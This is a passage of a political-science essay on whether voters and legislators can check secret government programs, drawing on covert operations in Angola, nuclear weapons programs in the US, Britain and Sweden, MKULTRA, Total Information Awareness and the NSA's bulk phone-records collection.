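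Nedal and Schramm searched about 1.8 million House and Senate floor speeches from 1945 to 1991 for terms such as "CIA" and "intelligence operations". They then used a statistical model to sort the matching speeches into ten topics by vocabulary. One topic was oversight of the agencies, and they measured attention by its estimated share of all floor speeches each year. Interest in intelligence rose in the late 1960s and peaked in 1975, when both houses were investigating the agencies. It peaked again in 1987, when Congress investigated the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and helped rebels in Nicaragua despite a ban.

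Nedal and Schramm then estimated the chance that the United States would start an operation against a given country in a given year. They controlled for who was president, the president's approval rating, election years, and whether the president's opponents controlled Congress. They also controlled for the target's power, whether it was a democracy, whether the Soviets were running a covert operation there, and how long ago the last American operation had begun. The estimated chance of a new operation was less than a third as high when attention was at its 90th percentile as when it was at its 10th.

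The size of this effect is quite uncertain. In the model that produced it, the coefficient on attention just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = −1.91), though it meets that threshold in the other three main models. The study has about 5,000 observations, one for each country in each year, but attention has only one value per year, so the analysis effectively compares 43 years. The result held when Nedal and Schramm repeated it with one observation per year.

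Reverse causation is unlikely, because if operations drew congressional attention, the two should rise together, but one fell as the other rose. A common cause is harder to rule out. Weariness after the Vietnam War, for example, could have made legislators more suspicious and presidents less eager to intervene. The data also include only operations that historians know about. If attention led officials to hide some operations better, their absence from the data would look like restraint.

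The evidence that voters restrained presidents is much weaker. Neither election years nor divided government had a significant effect, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a period with only eleven presidential elections. More popular presidents started more operations in two of the models, perhaps because they felt safer, but this result disappeared when Nedal and Schramm accounted for the target countries. A poll from December 1974, during a CIA scandal, found that 39 percent of Americans favored cutting back secret political operations, about 35 percent wanted to keep or expand them, and 26 percent were not sure. Nedal and Schramm conclude that officials did not generally treat public opinion as a constraint separate from Congress.

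Voters may still have mattered through their choice of legislators. In both parties, liberal members were more likely than conservative ones to talk about intelligence, so an election that sent more liberals to Washington should have increased attention to it. The election of November 1974, three months after Richard Nixon resigned, did send more liberals. This would be an example of selection, and it could have happened even if few of those voters were thinking about the CIA.

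### Angola

Records of the Ford administration's meetings about Angola show how attention affected the planning of a covert operation. Portugal was about to give up Angola, its colony. President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the Soviet- and Cuban-backed MPLA from taking power, and they considered secret aid to two rival groups. But in 1974 Congress had passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required presidents to report covert operations to six committees. The *New York Times* had then revealed the CIA's domestic spying, and both houses had begun their investigations.

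In February 1975, Kissinger told colleagues that he and Ford would authorize no covert operations until they had dealt with the reporting rules. By June, Ford wanted to go ahead and said they could not "sit here and worry about six Committees". The CIA's director, William Colby, answered that he was worried about "leakage and scandal". In July, Colby proposed sending the groups money to buy arms instead of sending them weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he said. When Kissinger asked for a larger sum, Colby replied that he would be wary of trying that while the House was working on the CIA's budget.

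At that point Congress had passed no law about Angola. The Senate did not vote to prohibit covert military aid until December 1975, and the Clark Amendment, which Ford signed the following June, kept a ban in place until 1985. The administration intervened on a smaller scale and less directly than Ford and Kissinger wanted. Fear of Congress had therefore influenced the operation while it was under way, which election results alone could hardly have done.

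Colby was mainly afraid of legislators, who could leak his plans, question him in public or cut his budget. But he also told Kissinger in September that they had a problem with "Congress and the public", and predicted "a great uproar" if people learned that the CIA was sending arms. He probably found the two fears hard to separate, since a hearing does more damage when voters are angry.

Attention also had side effects. The administration relied more on allies, including South Africa, and one official admitted to "fuzzing over" details when he briefed Congress. Presidents Carter and Reagan later encouraged other countries to help the Angolan rebels while denying it in public. American voters had even less control over those countries' operations than over the CIA's.

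The attention did not last either. In 1980 Congress reduced the number of committees that presidents had to inform from eight to two. Four years later, Reagan authorized the mining of Nicaragua's harbors without notifying the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, condemned him publicly, and Congress banned support for the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but officials secretly broke the ban. In Afghanistan, by contrast, members of both parties pressed Reagan to give rebels more help against the Soviets. The CIA was reluctant at first, partly because it feared another investigation like those of 1975.

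These results may not carry over to secret technical programs. A covert operation depends on deniability, so a single speech in the Senate can ruin it. Kissinger complained that he could not fight Congress over Angola without rallying the public, which would have revealed the operation. A weapons laboratory can carry on after a critical speech, and its managers may welcome an open debate if they expect to win it. Congress also paid attention in the 1970s largely because of scandals over spying on Americans and abuses of presidential power. A dangerous laboratory program with no obvious American victims might never get that attention.

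### Voters who are not watching yet

Colby feared an uproar among people who mostly had no opinion about Angola. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), V. O. Key called such potential reactions latent opinion. Latent opinion forms only when something catches people's attention, so polls reveal little about it and politicians have to guess what it would be.

The political scientist Douglas Arnold used a similar idea to explain how legislators vote. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), a legislator considers how inattentive voters would react if somebody explained her vote to them, and how likely an opponent or interest group is to do so before the next election. Voters can blame her only if they notice a bad effect, trace it to a government decision and see that she contributed to that decision.

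Latent opinion, meaning the views voters would form if they learned what officials had done, is the best reply to surveys that show how little voters know. Officials may fear what voters will learn later, but this depends on someone being able to inform them. For a secret program, that person is usually a leaker or a journalist, who may not know which legislators approved it.

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested whether politicians respond to voters on security. They asked current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, to imagine that armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon and that some had escaped back across the border. In the scenario, the government was considering an attack on their bases. Some members read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack, and others read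 that more than 75 percent opposed it. Members were more willing to attack when the public was in favor. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so the difference in answers very likely came from the information about voters. This is a considerable advantage over the historical studies, which have to separate the effect of public opinion from everything else that changed at the same time. But according to the study's supplementary information, only 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and 76 percent of those were former members. Many of them may never have faced voters again, so some of the effect could reflect a belief that governments ought to follow the public rather than a fear of losing an election.

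Tomz and his colleagues also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between imaginary parties or candidates with randomly varied policies. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This fits what Aldrich and his co-authors found in real elections, where voters could see how the candidates differed.

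In both experiments, however, the researchers gave participants information that secrecy would withhold. The Knesset members read that the media had covered the crisis extensively, that citizens were demonstrating and that polls showed a clear majority. The citizens read each party's or candidate's policy in a table. An official who approves a secret program has to guess what voters would think of it and whether they will find out in time for it to matter to her.

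### The chance of exposure in time

Suppose a secret program has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year, and the president who approved it has three years until the next election. The chance that it stays secret until then is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance that voters learn of it before the election is about 27 percent.

If exposure of a secret program would lower a legislator's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, the program lowers it by about 8 points on average, because it may never be exposed. Suppose the program also raises her chance by 10 points on average, because it might lead to a foreign success that she can announce. She would then accept the program if it were secret but reject it if voters could see it.

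She can also reduce the risk without changing the program. If telling fewer people halves the yearly chance of exposure, the chance that voters learn of the program in time falls to 14 percent and the average loss falls to about 4 points. But she may leave out people who would have told her the program was a bad idea. A rule like Hughes-Ryan raises the risk because it increases the number of people who know. If it doubled the yearly chance of exposure to 20 percent, the chance that voters learn of the program in time would rise to 49 percent.

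| Years in which exposure could still hurt the official | Chance of exposure at 10% a year | Chance of exposure at 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

The threat of exposure should therefore be strongest for people with long careers ahead of them. An intelligence officer who expects to work for another twenty years will probably still be there when the program becomes public, but the president will have left office long before. This may be one reason the CIA was often more cautious than the White House in the 1970s. But voters cannot remove intelligence officers, who have more to fear from Congress, the courts and their own superiors.

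The arithmetic also makes the lack of an election-year effect harder to interpret, because two opposing effects could cancel out. A president who fears the voters might avoid risks just before an election, but she might also take more of them because a program that starts in September is unlikely to become public by November.

A real program's chance of exposure would vary from year to year. It rises when reporters and committees are already investigating an agency, as they were in 1975, and when a program fails visibly. It is lower for a quiet program that appears to be going well, even if the program is reckless.

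### Disclosure after the fact

Officials would have more to fear if exposure were certain rather than a matter of luck, as the political scientist Michael Colaresi argued in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). People have little reason to support policies they can't see if they suspect that leaders are hiding incompetence or corruption. Colaresi's solution is for independent institutions to reveal later what leaders did in secret. Legislators with the power to investigate can do this, as can courts and journalists who use strong freedom of information laws. Citizens can then trust a government with secrets because they expect to judge its use of them afterwards.

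This makes concrete the condition Mokrosinska set for secrecy, that citizens must be able to check whether officials stay within the limits. It also gives leaders a selfish reason to accept oversight, since a government can ask more of people in a crisis if they trust it.

The argument depends on disclosure that officials cannot avoid. Colaresi accepts, as Nedal and Schramm note, that even strong oversight may not deter every abuse, because executives learn to avoid exposure. They can keep discussions out of writing or have an ally do the work, as American officials did in Angola. If a program is technical, outsiders may also be unable to tell from the records whether its managers took reasonable risks.

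Even reliable disclosure can come too late for an election. A law that released records after two years would let voters judge most decisions from the first half of a president's term, if the president ran again. But many programs would still be under way, giving agencies strong grounds to object. American rules generally require automatic declassification only after 25 years, with exceptions for the most sensitive records. By then, at least six presidential elections will have taken place and most of the officials responsible will have retired.

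## Secret weapons programs under changing governments

Elections replace the people in charge of a secret program whether or not voters have heard of it. Livingston hoped this turnover would be enough to defeat hidden schemes. Nuclear weapons programs are a good test of this, because several democracies started them in secret and continued them under new leaders, and historians can now read many of the files.

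### The Manhattan Project

By the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, the United States had spent about $2.2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its effort to build the bomb, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* At first the Roosevelt administration used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was moving faster and decided to ask Congress for $800 million.

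Very few members of Congress knew they were funding the Manhattan Project. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the number at seven or eight. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, briefed the leaders of each house. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell his staff. The leaders put the money under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no sign that anyone questioned it in the floor debates. Peacefare (2024) points out that wartime budgets were lump sums, so few members would have known the details of any military spending. When Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not write about it.

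*How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who complained that Edmondson's newspaper article on the subject contained errors and mostly repeated what historians already knew. But the main outline is reliable, because Patterson, the under secretary of war, described much of it at the time. In *Manhattan district* (1945), he told Stimson that he had just asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, to let him move more money to the project. He told the members that the total so far was $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object.

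Other members were less patient. About 120,000 people worked on the project, and their complaints about waste and expensive housing reached Congress. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own inspection trips to military sites, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for a while. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Legislators asked about the project's expense because they could see it, but hardly any of them knew enough to ask whether the country should build the weapon.

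In November 1944, voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb. His new vice president, Harry Truman, knew little about it. As a senator, Truman had led a committee on waste in war production, and the War Department had refused to let it visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. Truman accepted the assurances of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. He knew enough by 1943 to tell a friend that the plant had to do with a secret explosive weapon, but he did not get a full briefing until April 25, 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

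The outgoing vice president, Henry Wallace, had since 1941 belonged to the small group that set atomic policy. The Democrats dropped him from the ticket in 1944 for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Turnover therefore replaced a man who knew about the program with one who did not, whereas Livingston's argument depends on turnover having the opposite effect.

Truman had the legal power to stop the project, but he took office during a war, less than four months before the bomb was ready and after most of the money had been spent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's decision to use the bomb as one of noninterference with existing plans. The choice of Truman over Wallace may still have mattered, because Wallace later broke with Truman over policy toward the Soviet Union and might have handled the bomb differently. But voters could not have taken this into account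 because the project was secret, so the condition of visibility was not met at all.

Aftergood (2014) treats the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress, as the template for later secret programs. Its secrecy was imperfect, and there were more than 1,500 leak investigations, but none of the leaks led to a debate among voters before the bombing of Hiroshima.

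### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress tried to replace trust in a few leaders with formal oversight. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could also write legislation, which joint committees normally cannot do. These powers gave Congress a degree of formal control over a secret program that few legislatures have exceeded.

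Committee members did not always want the information. As late as 1949 they did not know how many bombs the country had, largely because they preferred not to be responsible for keeping the number secret. They also tended to want more weapons than the commission did. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman for it. Another member, Senator Edwin Johnson, let the secret debate slip on television that November, and in January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

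The committee therefore had the access and expertise that the later intelligence committees lacked, and it used them to speed up the program. Voters might well have approved, since polls in early 1950 found large majorities in favor of building the hydrogen bomb. But a committee that wants to expand a program is unlikely to look hard for its faults. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it did more to promote atomic energy than to supervise it.

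The 1952 election came too late to affect the hydrogen bomb. Vannevar Bush urged the government to put off the first full test so that the next president could decide whether to go ahead. Truman disliked the timing but would not order a delay, and the test took place on November 1, three days before the vote. Dwight Eisenhower learned the test's result as president-elect. Two weeks after the election, the government made a vague public announcement about thermonuclear research.

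### Dahl on experts and voters

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought these problems were more than early difficulties. In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He thought secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that affected more lives than any old-fashioned dictator's. But he did not think publishing everything would solve the problem, because the choices would still be too hard for most people to understand. He allowed that democracy might just need time to adjust.

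Three decades later, Dahl considered whether experts should control such a program if voters can't. He called rule by experts guardianship. Its defenders since Plato have wanted rulers who both know more than other people and are willing to pursue the common good. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, argues against guardianship, first on moral grounds. Someone has to decide whether it is right to threaten cities in order to prevent a war, and whether to retaliate once deterrence has failed. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and their work may even impair their judgment.

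Dahl also thought expert knowledge was less useful than it looks, because specialists know a lot about one thing and much of their advice rests on untested assumptions about how the world works. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics using common sense correctly predicted that the Soviets would copy them. As late as 1982, the warning center for North American air defense lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

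Dahl argued that the hardest decisions involve trade-offs under uncertainty that experts cannot settle. One of his examples compares a strategy that is more likely to prevent nuclear war, but would kill nearly every American if it failed, with one that is less likely to prevent war but would kill about a quarter of Americans if it failed. If the first carried a 2 percent risk of war and the second an 8 percent risk, each would kill about 2 percent of the population on average. An engineer can help estimate the risks, although in practice nobody knows them. But choosing between the strategies also depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one.

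Dahl's last objection is that people could not remove guardians who turned out to be foolish or selfish. This is a good argument against permanently handing power to experts. It has less force against elected officials who rely heavily on experts, since voters can remove those officials, and Dahl distinguished delegating authority from giving it away. The objection also does not solve the problem he raised in 1953, because even if guardians would choose badly, voters may still be unable to choose at all.

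In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren argues that nuclear strategy makes it even harder for voters to choose. A threat to retaliate works best if enemies believe it, so a candidate who would never fire the weapons has to sound like one who would. Voters who want to keep the weapons but never use them cannot tell which candidate agrees with them. Voters can therefore lack an alternative even when two candidates privately disagree. Van Buuren thinks a country could avoid this if it assumed that merely owning the weapons deters attack, but leaders who fear annihilation may not want to rely on that. Voters are left to judge the candidates' temperament, as many Americans tried to do with Barry Goldwater in 1964 and Donald Trump in 2016. This is a form of selection, and it is probably the only control voters have over a decision that a president may have to make in minutes.

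### Britain's bomb

Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb involved even fewer elected people than America's. In January 1947 the Labour prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers approved it in a secret cabinet committee. Two senior economic ministers who had objected to the cost a few months earlier were not on the committee. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision. Attlee later explained that he did not trust some of his colleagues with such secrets.

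Parliament heard about the bomb in May 1948, when the defense minister answered a prearranged question by saying that the government was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones. He refused to give details, and the press made little of it. So voters could have known about the bomb at the elections of 1950 and 1951, though not how much it cost, and neither main party made it an issue. The argument about war in the 1951 campaign was over whether Winston Churchill was too belligerent to be trusted with power.

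After winning the 1951 election, Churchill discovered that Labour had spent nearly £100 million on developing a British atomic bomb without telling Parliament. He had been attacking Labour for doing too little about atomic weapons, and he was surprised and rather impressed. His government continued the project and tested the bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952.

The newcomer in Livingston's account found the program on arrival and approved of it. Even if the program had been fully visible, little might have changed, since the leaders of both parties wanted the bomb. The United States had cut off atomic cooperation in 1946, Britain feared the Soviet Union, and ministers thought a great power should have its own weapon. These reasons explain the program far better than either election does.

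### Chevaline

Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's Polaris submarine missiles, continued through two changes of government. In the 1960s the Soviets began building a missile defense around Moscow, and British planners worried that it could stop Polaris. Chevaline used decoys and hardened warheads to get through. Harold Wilson's Labour government began studies before it lost power in 1970, Edward Heath's Conservatives took the project into development, and Wilson inherited it when he returned to office in 1974.

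Labour's manifesto for the election of October 1974 renounced any move toward a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that Chevaline only improved existing weapons, but few Labour voters would have drawn that distinction. Wilson told his cabinet little about the project, and his successor, James Callaghan, handled it in a small group of ministers. Parliament approved the money as part of larger defense totals that did not identify the project.

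The Conservatives won in May 1979, and in January 1980 the defense secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that the program existed and would cost about £1 billion. An early estimate had been £175 million at 1972 prices. Inflation explains much of the increase, but not all. The House's Public Accounts Committee later complained that Parliament had gone so long without a figure it could examine.

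The change of government probably helped expose the secret. Pym was preparing the case for replacing Polaris, and the announcement embarrassed Labour, many of whose members were demanding disarmament. But by then the government had already spent most of the money, and the Conservatives finished the project.

Britain wanted Chevaline because of Moscow's defenses, but Wilson and Callaghan had reason to fear how their own party would react to it. Fear of party members and voters led them to hide the program rather than cancel or shrink it. This helps explain why nobody argued about Chevaline in public, and the secrecy also made its rising cost easier to ignore.

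### Sweden

Sweden debated atomic weapons in public. Its defense researchers began studying them in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of the armed forces publicly recommended that the country consider acquiring them. Conservatives supported the idea, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander leaned toward a bomb at first, while the party's women's federation and Foreign Minister Östen Undén opposed it.

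A 1957 poll found that slightly more Swedes supported acquiring a nuclear bomb than opposed it. Over the next few years campaigners, writers and scientists argued about it in newspapers and meetings, and by 1961 opponents clearly outnumbered supporters. The Social Democrats held office by thin margins and could not risk a split, so a party committee chose to postpone the decision and let researchers continue studying protection against nuclear attack. By the time the party had to decide, few leaders still wanted a bomb. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

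No election forced this choice. The Social Democrats stayed in power throughout, and pensions mattered much more than the bomb in the 1958 campaign. The government held back because of what it anticipated, above all a revolt by its own members. All six conditions held at least loosely, though the condition of weight was the most doubtful. The delay also kept the decision reversible.

Strategy and cost also weighed against a Swedish bomb. Historians of the program, including Thomas Jonter, point out that a bomb would have taken money from the air force and that Swedish leaders expected some American help in a war. The United States also discouraged them from building one. Sweden probably waited in the late 1950s because of politics and never returned to the idea because of strategy and cost. The program's openness had limits. In 1985 a Swedish magazine reported that the permitted "protective"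 research had included more weapons-related work than the public had understood.

### Sentinel

Many historians think that President Lyndon Johnson chose to build Sentinel, an American missile defense system, mainly to protect himself from Republican attacks. By 1967 Republicans were accusing him of letting the Soviets get ahead in missile defense, which threatened to become an issue in the 1968 campaign, as the alleged missile gap had been in 1960. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought that a large defense against Soviet missiles would be futile. In a September 1967 speech, he explained why and announced Sentinel, a smaller system costing about $5 billion, to defend against a possible attack by China.

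Then the Army had to say where it would put the missiles, which would carry nuclear warheads. It chose sites near cities including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Residents who had shown little interest in the theory of deterrence cared a great deal about having nuclear weapons near their homes. Scientists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago helped organize the opposition there, and the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe had already explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat such a system. These scientists were the informed speakers that Lupia's shortcuts require, and they could speak freely because the basic physics was not secret.

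Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and his defense secretary suspended work on the Sentinel missile defense system within weeks. In March Nixon announced a revised system, Safeguard, which would protect missile silos in thinly populated states rather than cities. An amendment to stop it failed in the Senate that August on a 50–50 vote. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. The Army completed only one site, in North Dakota, which was in full operation for a few months.

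Nixon had not campaigned against Sentinel, and no other major candidate in 1968 promised to cancel it, so the election did not show whether voters wanted it. The change of president did make the plan easier to revise, because Nixon had no need to defend Johnson's version. Opponents worked mostly through senators and representatives who heard from angry constituents between elections. They got the system moved and helped change its purpose. The system ended because of its cost, the treaty, and doubts about whether it would work.

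| Program | Who knew | Change of leader | What changed | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | A few officials and seven or eight legislators | Truman, 1945 | Nothing | Visibility |
| British bomb | Six ministers; a bare mention in 1948 | Churchill, 1951 | Almost nothing | Weight and alternative; visibility in part |
| Chevaline | A few ministers in each party | Wilson, 1974; Thatcher, 1979 | Disclosure in 1980 | Visibility, then timing |
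| Swedish bomb | The public, from the 1950s | None | Delay, then abandonment | None outright; weight was doubtful |
| Sentinel | The public, from 1967 | Nixon, 1969 | Sites and purpose | Alternative in 1968 |

### Why a new president changes so little

Continuity like Britain's can occur because leaders of different parties sometimes agree. The legal scholar Michael Glennon offered a more troubling explanation in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He borrowed from Walter Bagehot, the nineteenth-century writer who argued that Britain's impressive old institutions distracted people from the ones that really governed. Glennon thinks that Congress, the courts and even the presidency now play the decorative role in American security policy, while a network of officials who manage the military and intelligence agencies makes most of the decisions. He calls these officials Trumanites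 because Truman signed the law that created the CIA and the National Security Council, as Tufts Now's *Shadow Government* (2014) explains. In his review of Glennon's book, Clifford Bob puts their number at several hundred.

Glennon argues that the officials respond to ordinary incentives rather than conspiring, and that elected politicians defer to them because the officials know more. His main evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama, who had criticized many of George W. Bush's policies, replaced him in 2009. Obama kept the military prison at Guantánamo Bay open and continued Bush's covert action programs, including cyberattacks on Iran. His lawyers tried to block lawsuits over secret programs, as Bush's had. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, said the new administration ended the agency's harsh interrogations but changed virtually nothing else in its existing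 programs.

Some of Glennon's evidence fits his theory badly. By 2012 Obama had ordered about six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had in eight years. The policy continued in name, but such a large increase suggests that Obama was not a figurehead, unless officials talked him into it. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, from the University of Virginia's law school, argues that the theory is only partly correct because the White House clearly led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba.

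Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, had already explained the same continuity differently in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that Bush's policies had changed between 2002 and 2008, before Obama inherited them. Reporters had exposed secret programs, and the Supreme Court had ruled against the government on detention and military trials. Congress had passed laws that limited some programs and gave others a firmer legal basis. Government lawyers and inspectors general had pushed for changes from inside. Because other institutions had already revised and approved the programs, Obama had less reason to change them than his campaign speeches suggested.

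The two explanations differ about what happened before the election. If Glennon is right, policy should also have been steady throughout Bush's presidency, but on detention and interrogation it plainly was not. Goldsmith better explains the programs that outsiders knew about, while Glennon better explains those they didn't, such as the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which continued under Obama without any public argument until a leak in 2013. That program had some checks, since a secret court and some legislators had approved it, but they had heard mainly from the government.

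Continuity alone does not show which explanation is right, because the secret intelligence Obama saw in office may also have changed his mind. Under any of these explanations, the 2008 election accounts for little of what happened to the programs, even though voters replaced the president's party and the candidates had publicly argued about some of the programs.

### When managers choose not to know

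Glennon describes officials who know what their agencies are doing. *Secret Innovation* (2024), by Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky, examines programs whose own managers did not know what their researchers were doing. In its formal model, a researcher wants to run controversial tests that a manager would have to approve, and secrecy inside the agency lets the researcher run them without asking.

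Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of working, and success would be worth 100 each to a manager and a researcher. Whoever authorizes the tests suffers political damage of 10, and whoever approves the finished product suffers 60. The other person suffers a quarter as much in each case. If the manager authorizes the tests and would later approve the product, he can expect 0.2 × (100 − 60) − 10 = −2, so he refuses. If the researcher runs the tests secretly on her own authority, she can expect 0.2 × (100 − 15) − 10 = 7, so she goes ahead. The manager can then expect 0.2 × (100 − 60) − 2.5 = 5.5. If he asked what she was doing, he would have to stop her and would get nothing. He is therefore better off not asking, even if asking took no effort and he would get a complete answer.

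Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a means of mind control. CIA director Allen Dulles approved the program in April 1953 and put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge. Dulles exempted $300,000 for the program from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. In San Francisco, prostitutes brought men to a CIA safe house, where staff drugged and watched them. Dulles had authorized research on drugs that alter behavior, but he and most other managers did not learn how the team was conducting it.

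Gottlieb never said why he kept the details from his superiors, so the explanation rests on circumstantial evidence. Some managers later claimed that they would have stopped the experiments had they known, but one would expect them to say that in any case. Dulles's response to the death of Frank Olson, an Army employee, is better evidence. Later in 1953, Olson fell to his death from a hotel window after Gottlieb's team had drugged him without his knowledge. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing his judgment but did not order a wider review, and the experiments continued. This fits a manager who doesn't want to know more better than it fits the model's prediction that managers shut down the abuses they discover.

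Secrecy can also protect good ideas. The Air Force was slow to develop a reconnaissance satellite in the 1950s, partly because its civilian head, Donald Quarles, insisted on approving every experimental model himself and thought the technology unproven. The project moved ahead as Corona after the CIA took it over in secret, though Sputnik had also changed minds by then. Corona's photographs later helped show there was no missile gap. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress tolerates secrecy inside agencies partly because it wants such inventions and partly because sharing information about them more widely would help foreign spies learn of them.

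But this kind of secrecy weakens an election's effect even on programs that a new president would want to stop. The president can appoint a new CIA director, who can ask for a briefing, but the managers giving it may have deliberately avoided learning the most damaging facts. John F. Kennedy's victory in 1960 changed the party in the White House, and a new director replaced Dulles a year later, but the tests on unwitting people continued until the CIA's own inspector general objected in 1963.

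Gottlieb destroyed MKULTRA's files in 1973 on the order of Richard Helms, then the CIA director. When investigators exposed the program in the following years, Gottlieb had to testify before the Senate, and he later faced lawsuits from victims and their families. By then, Dulles and the three presidents in office during the main years of the experiments had died.

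## What voters do once a program is exposed

When MKULTRA became public, voters could no longer punish anyone who had approved it. Three programs that the government started after the September 11, 2001 attacks became public while a president responsible for them was still in office. Exposure meets the visibility condition, so these cases test the other five: attribution, weight, an alternative, timing and control.

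### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research program to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and people's personal records for suspicious patterns. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began it in early 2002 and put John Poindexter in charge. Poindexter, a retired admiral, had been Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran–Contra affair. DARPA did not hide TIA, but few people noticed it until newspapers wrote about it in November 2002, days after the midterm elections.

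Congress acted long before the next national election, which was two years away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA had $137.5 million in fiscal year 2003 for research that could feed into TIA, and the Pentagon wanted $169.2 million for 2004. In early 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, got Congress to demand a detailed report on the program. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer, senators publicized another project from Poindexter's office, an online market where traders could have bet on assassinations and terrorist attacks, and Poindexter resigned. In September Congress cut off TIA's money and closed the office, ending what Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) called "a festering public controversy".

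The bill that defunded TIA still allowed spending on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). A classified annex described the tools. Agencies could use them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not U.S. citizens. Most people who followed the story probably thought the bill banned the government from using TIA's technology in any other program, as Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program* reported.

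National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced two of TIA's most important parts to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. A company with a $19 million contract for the prototype told its subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project would now be called Basketball. The other part, Genoa II, was renamed Topsail. When Wyden asked at a hearing in February 2006 whether Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies, the director of national intelligence and the FBI director said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

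Public anger therefore ended part of TIA and moved part of it out of sight. David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, had predicted this in IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA*, saying that closing the office did not eliminate data mining but drove it "underground". The move may even have made the research worse for privacy, the issue that had upset people, because the new sponsor may have dropped or cut back the prototype's privacy tools. On the other hand, the limits on using the tools against Americans were new, Topsail was running out of money by 2006, and the documents National Journal obtained did not show the NSA using TIA's tools to eavesdrop on Americans.

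Congress wrote the exception, so the agencies did not defy Congress by using it. But a classified annex kept voters from knowing how much of the program had survived. The Associated Press reported in February 2004 that some of the projects had moved to intelligence offices, but that year's presidential campaign ignored the subject and pollsters asked little about it.

### The NSA's phone records

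The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on President Bush's authority. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. From 2006 the agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that nearly all call records were relevant, because the NSA could not know in advance which ones it would need.

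*USA Today* described the NSA's collection of phone records in May 2006, but phone companies disputed parts of the story and officials would not confirm it. On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and the government could no longer avoid discussing the program.

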